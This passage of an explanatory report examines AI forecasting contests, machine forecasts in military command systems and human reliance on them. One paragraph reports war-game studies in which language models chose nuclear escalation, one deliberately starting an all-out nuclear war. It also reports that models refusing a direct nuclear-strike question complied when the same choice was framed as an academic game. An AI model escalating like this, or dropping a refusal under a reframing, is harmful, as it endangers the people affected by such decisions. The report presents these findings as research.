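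This comparison rests on little human data. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data, Dominus (2026) reports that 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions had been settled by August 2026. The language models answered different questions, most of them later. To compare the two groups, ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from each forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on questions where the market scored 0.100, beating it by 0.017. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on the questions it answered.

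The comparison therefore assumes that a given lead over the market represents the same skill in 2026 as in 2024. Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) that the comparison is an extrapolation, not a head-to-head contest. It has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

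### Whether the machines know more than the market

For market questions, forecasters see the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due, so a system that merely copied this price would look like a good forecaster.

Dominus compared 527 entrants with the market and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. Many of the 442 were weak systems, so that number is poor evidence about the best agents. No entrant was demonstrably more accurate than the market after a correction for the number of tests, which is necessary because a few of 527 entrants will beat the market by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Tested alone, each would count as significantly more accurate (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Other people had also singled out both before the analysis, so they may well have a real advantage, but the evidence is only suggestive.

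ForecastBench scores entrants against the market price on the day forecasts are due. That price reflects ten more days of news than the hint, so it is slightly harder to beat. About half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so there was little left to forecast on them.

A government that can look up the price in a busy market may therefore gain little accuracy from an agent. An agent should be more useful where there is no market, but most ForecastBench results don't measure this. In one experiment, the benchmark's own baseline models, which can't read the news, scored 51.5 on market questions without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored about 71 by copying it. Agents with access to news would surely do better than 51.5 without a price, though these figures don't show by how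 much.

### The Metaculus Cup and the match against professionals

The Metaculus Cup is a public tournament in which people and AIs answer the same questions. Each season has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, and they have included whether the United States would attack Iran. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and an AI came third. The summer Cup ended on September 5 with AIs in first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times. The summer questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of a cruise ship.

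The Cup rewards forecasters for staying close to the right answer for as long as possible, so an agent that updates its forecasts constantly has an advantage over a person who has to fit forecasting around a job. Constant updating would be useful to a government too. But the Cup has only fifty questions, so luck could have affected the results a lot, and the people who enter aren't necessarily the best forecasters in the world. The winning bot's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Much of the bot's skill probably comes from language models that anyone, including an adversary, can rent.

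Metaculus also runs a more controlled match between a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their track records, and a team of the ten best bots. For the spring 2026 match, it picked the bots by their scores on 198 separate questions, so that it wouldn't simply choose those that happened to do well in the match itself. The two teams then answered 99 questions on subjects from elections and geopolitics to space and sports. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots had the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

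Each team's forecast for a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts. The score compares the probabilities that the teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A negative score means that the professionals did better. The bots lose many points when they are confident and wrong. If the professionals give an event a 50% chance and the bots give it 1%, the bots lose 391 points if it happens and gain only 68 if it doesn't.

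| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On yes-or-no questions, an average score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, for example 57% instead of 70%. A score of −0.26 means a probability about a quarter of 1% lower. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time (p = 0.935).

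The teams may not have been equal, because the margin of error in spring was wide enough that the professionals could have been ahead by almost five points or behind by more than two. Individual professionals also did better than the team result suggests. Four of the ten ranked above every bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

Forecasting bots improved faster than expected. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would outperform its professional forecasters by mid-2027. That projection was for single models with standard instructions. Within months, teams of specialized agents had almost matched the professionals.

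### How far the results carry over to leaders' questions

These contests cover many subjects, and a good average can hide weakness in one of them. If a tenth of the questions are about geopolitics, and the bots lose those by ten points on average but win the rest by one, their overall score is −0.1, which looks like a tie. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a finding that many forecasters think AI is strong on data-rich subjects such as weather, sports and finance but struggles with geopolitical judgment, where data is sparse. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but the overall scores aren't enough to refute it. Li, Li and Cong scored geopolitics separately, but with only 34 questions. One Claude model's Brier score on them was 0.102 and a newer one's was 0.229, so the sample is probably too small to be very useful.

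The questions also cover short periods. The Metaculus Cup lasts about four months, which suits a foreign ministry following a crisis but not a defense ministry choosing which ships to build for the 2040s. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the article's reporters he thinks human judgment still has an edge in forecasting years ahead. Competent agents haven't existed for long enough to test this.

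Leaders have secret information that forecasting contests exclude. An intercepted order could matter more than everything in the newspapers, and an agent without access to it would be at a serious disadvantage. An agent on a classified network might use such reports well, but its record in public contests would be only indirect evidence of that.

In a forecasting contest, someone else has already chosen the question and defined it precisely. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench's market questions include whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, which is nothing like what Good Judgment's clients ask. A leader's hardest problem may be noticing that a question needs asking, and a contest can't test whether forecasters would foresee a surprise that no question writer thought of.

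Leaders also need to know what would happen if they chose one option rather than another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

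However, machine forecasts are much cheaper and faster. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, a foreign ministry could ask an AI agent about hundreds of possible crises every morning.

### Why tests on past events mislead

Developers often test an agent on questions that are already settled, a method known as backtesting. It is fast and lets them rerun the same question with different instructions. But searching adds a source of leakage besides the model's training, because a search may return a misdated article or one updated after the event.

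Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't solve the problem. Training on later news changes the numbers a model uses to produce every answer, and an instruction doesn't change them back. A model that has read about a coup may avoid mentioning it but still give extra weight to the barracks rumors that turned out to matter. Metaculus cites research that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know the outcomes.

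Even a small leak of answers into a backtest can make a system falsely appear as good as superforecasters. AIA Forecaster had a reported Brier score of 0.108 in backtests, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters' median, and 1.65% of its search results reportedly contained leaked information. If leaks gave away the answers to 3% of the questions and reduced the scores on those to zero, a system exactly as good as the superforecasters would score 0.111 × 0.97 ≈ 0.108, which would account for the whole reported advantage. Leaks could easily affect 3% of the questions, because an agent reads many search results for each one. The system also did about as well as the market on 64 live questions, but that was too few to show which was better.

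Backtests are still useful for improving an agent if the events happened after the model's training ended and the agent can search only a frozen archive of news from before the events. Several systems whose developers used strict backtests later did well in live contests.

### Reasoning through an unfolding war

One study avoided most of these problems by using a war that began after the models' training had ended. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) chose 11 moments from the first days of the 2026 Middle East conflict, from February 27 to March 6. At each moment, they gave the models only news that had already been published. The models answered 42 questions with checkable outcomes across the 11 moments, as well as five open-ended questions.

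The models often based their forecasts on incentives, deterrence and material limits rather than political rhetoric, and some predicted escalation before the fighting began. They were more reliable on economic and logistical developments, such as those around Qatar's halt to energy production, than on political signals and changes of leadership. Their early forecasts tended to predict rapid containment, but as news accumulated, they shifted toward predicting a longer conflict entrenched in the region.

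An AI agent might help a government anticipate fuel shortages, but decisions about war often depend on judging another leader's intentions, which the models did less well. The models' early optimism might also have misled a government when it had the most choices.

The study is weak evidence of forecasting skill, and its authors say they did not intend it as a forecasting benchmark. They chose the moments partly by asking five people in the region which events they remembered most vividly. Such moments are mostly dramatic, so the study has the same flaw as a test made up only of disasters. A stronger test would also ask skilled human forecasters the same questions at the same time.

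### The prediction that AI would not outperform trained people

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially teams of people with simple automated tools. They argued that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove, and that skilled people are already close to the limit of possible accuracy.

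In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gave a 60% probability that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people working without AI at forecasting by the end of November 2026. The prediction would count as correct if AI either beat superforecasters or got a better Brier score than a well-regarded platform, on a representative set of questions.

The results so far don't clearly refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. On ForecastBench, language models probably match superforecasters, and the professional team was still very slightly ahead in the summer match. The best bot in that match ranked above six of the ten professionals, but it was the best of 274 bots, so it was probably lucky. The Cup is better evidence against the prediction, though it had few questions and only some were geopolitical.

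The unpredictability of human decisions makes global affairs hard for everyone to forecast, so it is no reason to expect people to stay ahead of machines. Some skeptics of AI forecasting relied on it anyway. In interviews that the Atlantic Council published in early 2026, Tess deBlanc-Knowles said she wouldn't trust AI to forecast global affairs reliably, because so much depends on human decisions that don't follow predictable patterns.

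If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, machines can catch up with the best human forecasters but will then stop improving. The bots' gain between spring and summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.784), which fits their view but would also be expected from two noisy matches in a row. The limit may not be so close, however. Agents still make errors that developers should be able to fix, and in the earlier tournaments superforecasters were far more accurate than ordinary volunteers, so much of what looked like chance to most people was predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction will have failed if the bots pull clearly ahead of the professionals over the next few seasons, and do so on geopolitical questions in particular.

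## Forecasts in military command centres

Language models have almost caught up with professional forecasters in contests that use public questions, most of which stay open for weeks or months. A command staff, the officers who plan and run operations for a commander, has shorter deadlines and secret data, and its enemies try to hide the answers to its questions.

### What a command staff wants to know

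Commanders want to know what an enemy will do next, where and when it will attack, and how much fuel, ammunition and spare parts their own forces will need. Ministers are more likely to ask whether there will be a war.

| | Supply officer | Operations staff | Minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical question | When will this brigade run short of shells? | Will the enemy attack this town in the next three days? | Will the neighboring country invade this year? |
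| Main data | The army's own stock and repair records | Satellite images, radar, intercepted signals, past attacks | Intelligence estimates, diplomatic reports, news |
| Time to decide | Hours to weeks | Minutes to days | Days to months |
| Can outsiders score the forecasts? | Rarely, because stock levels are secret | Rarely, because the warnings are secret | Sometimes, because everyone can see whether a war began |

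Supply forecasts are probably the easiest to make, because an army keeps its own records and sees thousands of breakdowns. But *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) points out that commanders struggle to get accurate data about their own forces, since units with poor communications may not report their location or condition. Ammunition use is harder to forecast than engine failures, because the number of interceptors a navy fires depends on how many missiles the enemy launches.

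Physics makes some military forecasts reliable, such as where a ballistic missile will land. Forecasting an enemy's decisions is much harder. Probasco and colleagues compare it with forecasting the weather. Scientists have measured the weather closely for a long time and understand the laws it follows well, but they can still predict it reliably only about a week ahead. Human decisions follow no such laws, and a model built to forecast uprisings may have only a few hundred past cases to learn from.

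Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect data. If an opponent at rock, paper, scissors chooses at random, the best possible forecast gives each move a one-in-three chance. Armies are more predictable because they have habits and need roads and fuel, but a commander who knows the enemy is looking for patterns has a reason to break them.

An operations staff has an advantage over a minister because it faces similar events repeatedly. During a long insurgency it may see hundreds of attacks, enough to score its forecasts properly. Decisions to go to war offer less repetition. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) observe in *Integrators at War* that armed forces rehearse and continually improve their procedures for using force, whereas each decision to start a war typically involves a new enemy. Bad advice to strike first is also nearly impossible to expose, because nobody can find out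 whether the other side would have attacked.

### The Global Information Dominance Experiments

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that some forecasts were starting to incorporate machine learning, citing the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE). US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, ran these experiments with NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks.

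The first experiment, in December 2020, was a tabletop exercise in which software searched old satellite images and alerted several commands to changes in an adversary's routine. The second, in March 2021, involved all 11 US combatant commands and three software tools called Cosmos, Lattice and Gaia, according to NORAD and USNORTHCOM's *U.S. Northern Command executes the second in a series* (2021). The scenario for GIDE 3, in July 2021, involved a rival major power and threats to supply routes such as the Panama Canal.

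The tools combined data from satellites, radar, undersea sensors and intelligence sources, and one also used social media. At a Pentagon briefing, transcribed in *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021), General Glen VanHerck, who led both commands, described how an alert works. Software counts the cars in a parking lot at a place of interest and learns the usual number. When the count differs from that number by more than a set amount, the software sends an alert, and officers can direct a satellite to look more closely.

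This is mostly detection. In Sherman Kent's terms, the software detects the airfield, and a person still has to judge whether the other side will lengthen the runways. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who planned the first three experiments, gave Air Force Magazine a similar example. A machine flags an unusual number of vehicles at a bomber base, and an analyst combines this with other intelligence and forecasts that the adversary might be preparing something.

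How useful such alerts are depends on the threshold. Suppose that software watches 1,000 sites once a day and that the counts at each vary around their average in the usual bell-shaped pattern. If it sends an alert whenever a count is more than two standard deviations above average, ordinary variation alone will produce about 23 alerts a day. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the number falls to

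1,000 × 0.00135 ≈ 1.4 alerts a day

or nearly 500 a year, perhaps none of which precedes an attack. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but also a greater chance of missing real preparations. Under the cost-loss rule, 500 false alarms are tolerable if each costs only another satellite image. They would be intolerable if each led a commander to move ships.

VanHerck claimed that the tools gave commanders days of warning instead of minutes or hours, but he did not say how many days or how often the warnings were right. He gave a more specific figure in an interview with Breaking Defense, but only as a hypothetical, asking readers to imagine that the United States had noticed Russia's buildup near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 three days sooner. The example also shows why early detection isn't the same as a good forecast. Russia did not invade until the following February, and noticing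 the buildup three days sooner would not have helped anyone predict whether it would invade that spring or later.

Much of the gain in time seems to come from faster processing. VanHerck stressed that the information already existed and that analysts had sometimes studied it for days before sharing it. If a satellite photographs a convoy on Monday and an analyst reports it on Thursday, a machine that reports it on Monday saves three days. That could be extremely valuable to a commander, but it does not predict what the convoy will do next.

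The public accounts contain little evidence of forecasting accuracy. *NORAD, USNORTHCOM lead 3rd Global Information Dominance Experiment*, the NORAD and USNORTHCOM announcement that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, quotes VanHerck on giving commanders "both current and predictive information," but includes no hit rate, false alarm rate or comparison with analysts working without the tools. Air Force Magazine reports that the first three experiments relied mainly on historical data. GIDE 3 drew on 120 days of geopolitical events. Testing on past events is a sensible start, but knowledge of the outcomes can leak into the test, especially if the people who set the thresholds already know what happened.

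VanHerck judged the experiments by whether they persuaded the Pentagon to move faster. AFCEA's *NORTHCOM and NORAD Send Demand Signal to the Defense Department* reports that after GIDE 2 he told reporters his objectives had been achieved, and described them as showing the value of shared information and sending the department a "demand signal." An experiment can meet those objectives without producing an accurate forecast. The Pentagon keeps much of GIDE 3 secret, so better measurements may exist. From what is public, the experiments are good evidence that 11 commands could share data and alerts, but very weak evidence that machine learning had improved military forecasts.

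### Raven Sentry

Raven Sentry came much closer to a real test of forecasting. Intelligence staff at the US-led headquarters in Kabul developed it with commercial engineers in 2019 and 2020, as American troops withdrew, leaving fewer people to watch for attacks. Thomas Spahr, a US Army colonel, described the project in a 2024 article in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College.

The system estimated the risk of insurgent attacks on district and provincial centers. It learned from records of past attacks and combined them with unclassified data, including weather, news reports, social media and commercial satellite images. Insurgents had habits that a model could learn, such as attacking in mild, dry weather and on dark nights. Some attacks also resembled those on Soviet forces in the same places in the 1980s.

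By October 2020, according to Spahr, Raven Sentry was about 70% accurate, which was similar to human analysts, and it worked much faster. The Economist explained that this figure meant an attack followed about 70% of the time when the system put the probability at 80–90%. If so, the system was somewhat overconfident, but a commander could correct for this by treating those forecasts as 70%.

The value of a warning that comes true 70% of the time depends on how common attacks are. Attacks in Afghanistan were common, so the 70% can't be compared directly with the 14% in the earlier example of a model for detecting new wars. If a given town was attacked in 5% of the periods that the warnings covered, an attack was 14 times as likely as usual after a warning. If the figure was 50%, an attack was only 1.4 times as likely. Broad warnings are also easier to get right than narrow ones, because an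 attack somewhere in a violent province within two weeks may be likely regardless of the weather. The 70% also describes only the strongest warnings, so it doesn't measure how many attacks came without one.

Spahr's comparison with human analysts is useful because the headquarters was losing analysts, and a machine that only matched them could still help by monitoring more places. But the figure comes from the military's own account of its project. A stronger test would have had analysts and the machine forecast the same attacks independently.

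Raven Sentry ended with the United States' withdrawal from Afghanistan in August 2021, not because it had failed. Its users had little time to learn whether it would stay accurate or whether insurgents would adapt. Another headquarters could not simply have taken it over, since a model of the Taliban's habits would probably be of little use against a regular army. Probasco and colleagues warn that models often fail in conditions unlike those they were trained on, as models of shopping and traffic did when the pandemic changed people's habits in 2020.

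### Predictive tools in current command systems

In March 2026 the US deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System an official military program, according to tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, which relays a Reuters report. Maven, a command system built by the software company Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones, radar and other sensors. It also identifies objects such as vehicles and weapons depots, which is detection rather than forecasting.

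Officials describe newer uses of Maven that are closer to forecasting, mainly about the military's own forces. In September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the department was using Maven for logistics, readiness, budgeting, and modeling and simulation. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) also reports him saying that the recent war with Iran had shown the need for a better view of munitions stocks. NDTV's *AI That Edits Your Photos Now Drops Bombs From Sky* describes Maven as designed to help forecast supply needs, but gives no accuracy figures. An up-to-date inventory would improve such forecasts even with a very simple model.

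*Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 report from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, lists an AI system at Northern Command. The system is intended to help the command better anticipate, monitor and respond to destabilizing activities in its region. Anticipating them would require forecasts, but this description states the system's purpose and doesn't show how well it works.

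The same audit gives the best public evidence of what GIDE has achieved since 2021. The Pentagon's AI office now runs the series, and by the time of the audit it had held twelve events using live data. US Central Command said that tools demonstrated at one event increased tenfold the number of targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours. Another event joined two data systems so that planners could see immediately whether they had the supplies for a proposed operation. GAO also found that the Pentagon had no framework for tracking progress across its command and control projects. It recommended creating one, and still listed that recommendation as open in February 2026.

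Companies make bolder claims. Probasco and colleagues collected several, including one from the defense contractor Leidos, which advertises that its GLIMPS system gives "accurate, global forecasts" up to five years ahead. The system searches millions of public data points for links between poverty, environmental damage, political instability and social tension. The quoted advertisement gives no accuracy scores. The best public models do badly at forecasting new wars even a few months ahead, so a buyer should want to see GLIMPS's past forecasts before believing the claim. The French company Thales offers Anticipe, which combines a war game with machine learning, and Rebellion Defense sells software that predicts the paths of moving objects. Software can much more plausibly predict a ship's path over the next hour than instability five years ahead, although vendors describe both in similar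 language.

Public information about NATO and China mostly describes the forecasting capabilities they want. NATO's 2021 warfighting concept calls for better "strategic anticipation." A Chinese national plan from the same year calls for better monitoring and early warning in emergencies, and China's army has asked developers for software to support decisions by battalion and company commanders. The Chinese company StarSee markets a "Real-time Combat Intelligence Guidance System." None of this shows whether either side has an accurate forecasting system. Secret systems could be much better than the public ones, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from criticizing bad systems.

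Stanley said that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI site, had added models from OpenAI and xAI to Google's Gemini. Ordinary American staff officers can therefore now use the kinds of commercial language models that do well in forecasting contests, but it is not publicly known how well these models forecast from military data.

### Models that recommend moves

Many of these products recommend actions as well as describing the situation. GIDE 3 included a program called Matchmaker that suggested ways to deter or defend against an adversary. Recommendations also depend on judgments about which outcomes are better, so a program that forecasts accurately could still give terrible advice, and cautious advice doesn't show that a program's forecasts are accurate.

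War-game research on language models examines what they recommend and choose. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), both sides made nuclear threats or signals in 95% of games. Claude crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of games but never started an all-out nuclear war. Gemini deliberately started one, and GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because of accidents built into the simulation. The models never made even symbolic concessions when they were losing. Their responses can also depend on how researchers present the decision. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine models tested would play when the same decision was a move in an academic game. These results are good reasons not to let a language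 model choose a crisis strategy unsupervised, but they aren't evidence about forecasting, because the models were choosing moves in invented conflicts rather than giving probabilities that anyone could check against real events.

### Whether earlier warning gives leaders more time

VanHerck's main argument for the GIDE tools was that they create "decision space," meaning time and options for leaders. When warning comes late, he argued, leaders can only react, and may feel forced to escalate. With a few more days, they could call the other side, consult allies, send a public message or position forces to deter an attack. A reporter at the July 2021 briefing asked whether the tools might instead create a self-fulfilling prophecy by feeding a biased view of an adversary's intentions. VanHerck replied that the tools would have the opposite effect, because earlier awareness creates stability,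 and that people would still make all the decisions.

The opposing argument is that both sides will get such tools and act faster because of them. But the same software can slow a crisis down or speed it up, depending on what leaders do with the time it saves. Suppose each side needs three days to notice the other's latest move and one day to respond. Together they make three moves in 12 days. If software lets both sides notice moves immediately and leaders spend the three days saved on deliberation, there are still three moves, but each gets four days of thought instead of one. If leaders keep responding within a day, there are 12 moves.

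Military organizations have strong reasons to choose speed. A side that waits four days may fear that its opponent will act in one. VanHerck said that the experiments spur faster decisions and that the United States must outpace its competitors. Japan's defense plan aims to use AI to speed up decisions by 2027, and in a 2020 report, Australia's defense scientists expected adversaries that adopt AI to decide much faster. Probasco and colleagues add that commanders may be pressed to decide faster and with fewer staff because the software makes this seem possible.

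A policy brief from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that leaders want AI to reduce uncertainty, but relying on it adds uncertainty about whether the system has failed. A badly trained or insecure system could supply false information that leads to unintended escalation. If a government discovers during a crisis that someone has tampered with its system, it might doubt that its forces can survive an attack and decide to strike first. The brief recommends using AI for narrow questions that suit it and having people interpret an adversary's intentions. For example, AI could count the bombers at a base, while people judge whether they are there for an exercise or an attack.

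VanHerck's argument is most convincing when the warning comes days ahead and the first response is easy and reversible, such as a telephone call. It is weaker when the response is to move forces, because the adversary may have its own software to detect such movements. Commands could test which effect is stronger by running the same simulated crisis several times, with neither side, one side or both sides using the tools, and comparing how long leaders deliberate and how often the crisis escalates.

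## Trusting a machine forecast too much or too little

Extra days of warning help only if leaders trust the forecast the right amount. Appropriate reliance means following the forecast when it is better than one's own judgment and not otherwise. This is hard because nobody can tell in advance which of two probabilities for a single event is better. People therefore need a rule that works well over many decisions, and the best rule often uses both the forecast and their own judgment.

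### An analyst with a secret report

Suppose a model that reads only public sources gives a 10% chance that a country will attack its neighbor within a month. An intelligence analyst has a secret report, which the model lacks, that the country's army has moved blood supplies to the border. She thinks such a report is six times as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the model's odds by six:

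odds of attack = (10 / 90) × 6 = 60 / 90

This is a probability of 40%. The analyst could go wrong in several ways:

| | What the analyst does | Her forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reliance | Combines the report with the model's forecast | 40% |
| Automation bias | Reads the report but assumes the model must be right | 10% |
| Complacency | Stops reading reports carefully because the model is usually right, and misses this one | 10% |
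| Loss of skill | Reads the report but, after years of copying the model, can't judge what it means | Unpredictable |
| Algorithm aversion | Dismisses the model and updates from even odds | 86% |

If a precaution costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, the cost-loss rule says a government should take it when the probability of that loss is 40%, but not when it is 10%. At 86%, the government might also take a step that makes sense only above 50%, such as mobilizing.

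The calculation assumes that the report is new to the model. If the model had already been given news of field hospitals near the border, its 10% would reflect some of the same preparations, and multiplying by six would count them twice. The analyst therefore needs to know what information the model was given, which may be hard to find out.

Complacency tends to get worse as machines improve. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review that found people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The better system can still be safer. If a model is wrong in 20% of cases and its users catch half of the errors, 10% of its forecasts mislead them. If a better model is wrong in 4% of cases and nobody checks it, 4% of its forecasts mislead them. But the remaining errors may be concentrated in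 cases like the secret report, where a person could have caught them.

There is much less evidence on whether forecasters lose skill. Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025), in *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, interviewed 21 experts about the harms of forecasting and built on a Microsoft list of harms that includes devaluing people's expertise. Interviews can identify a danger, but to measure it, researchers would need to test how well analysts forecast without the machine, both before and after using it for a long time.

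Military accidents have involved both too much trust in machines and too little. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries misidentified friendly aircraft in two accidents that killed three people, partly because crews tended to leave the system on its automated settings. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Both systems were identifying aircraft, not forecasting.

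### Identifying aircraft with an AI's advice

Experiments on automation bias in national security have mostly used similar tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to use the shapes of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether the advice was right or wrong.

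People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that further knowledge makes them more discerning.

Some of this switching looks like automation bias but is probably a sensible response to finding the task difficult. Participants identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses nothing by following an AI that has supposedly passed extensive tests. People who got every practice aircraft right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

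In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets' training may have helped, but the experiment can't show this, because cadets differ from other young people in many ways.

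The cadets apparently rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of rounds compared with 45.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. It covers 516 rounds, nearly all of the roughly 519 in which cadets should have received AI advice (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, AI advice in 44% of rounds). If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it was counted as rejecting correct advice. The result on wrong advice is more useful, because switching to a wrong answer is clearly an error.

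Even that result may not carry over to forecasts. In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice by looking at the aircraft again, but an analyst given a 10% probability of war next month can't check it against events that haven't happened yet.

### Professionals who discounted advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested how people use advice about the future. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a final estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved toward the advice:

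weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who raises their estimate from 40% to 46% after receiving advice of 60% has given that advice a weight of 0.3. Earlier research found that people typically give another person's advice a weight of 0.30 to 0.35, although averaging the two estimates (a weight of 0.5) would generally be more accurate.

In experiments, members of the public trusted algorithms more than they trusted people. When they guessed how heavy a man was from a photograph, they gave advice a weight of 0.45 if it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 if the same advice was labeled as coming from other people. In another experiment, 66% chose to have their bonus depend on an algorithm's estimate rather than their own.

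The researchers then compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often. Both groups guessed the man's weight and answered three forecasting questions. The professionals relied little on any advice. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice was labeled as human, but the public's were more accurate when it was labeled as an algorithm's. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals lost accuracy by discounting the algorithm's advice.

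That conclusion depends on only three questions:

| Question | Advice | Did it happen? | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Tesla deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016? | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Would a North American or EU government, or the EU itself, impose sanctions over a cyberattack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016? | 12% | Yes, on December 29 | 0.77 |
| Would Britain formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017? | 54% | Yes | 0.21 |

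The advice came from a forecasting tournament with a good record, but it was poor on these questions. Its average Brier score was 0.34, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The comparison between the groups could have changed if a few events had turned out differently. The stronger finding is that the professionals hardly changed their minds. They discounted human advice too, so this looks more like confidence in their own judgment than a dislike of algorithms.

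*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of 2,000 national security officials, treats overconfidence as a problem to overcome, which suggests that the professionals are not accurate enough to justify such confidence.

### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether machine forecasts would improve a crowd's predictions. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes SAGE, a system that competed from April to November 2019. In all, 1,085 people recruited online answered 398 questions on subjects such as battle deaths, oil prices and disease outbreaks.

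The researchers randomly assigned 547 people to three versions of SAGE. One showed charts of past data, another added machine forecasts, and a third also let people adjust the machine's settings. The other 538 people, the control group, used a separate platform without charts or machine forecasts. The charts and machine forecasts were available for 177 questions. The machine forecasts came from simple statistical models that project a series, such as an exchange rate, from its past values.

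SAGE's best method had a Brier score of 0.3065 on the scale from 0 to 2, about 10% better than the 0.3398 of the best method using only the control group. Little of this improvement came from adding machine forecasts directly. SAGE's best method also used the control group's forecasts, so it drew on about twice as many people. According to the researchers' analysis, 31% of the improvement came from a better way of pooling the control group's forecasts, another 66% from including SAGE's own participants, and the remaining 3% from adding machine forecasts to the pool.

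The machine forecasts may have helped indirectly, because many SAGE participants had seen them. On questions where SAGE's strongest model was available, the pooled forecasts of people with access to machine forecasts were 6% more accurate than those of people without access, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Access helped skilled forecasters but not average ones, perhaps because skilled forecasters were better at recognizing when a machine forecast was wrong. A government that simply shows every official a machine forecast may therefore see little benefit.

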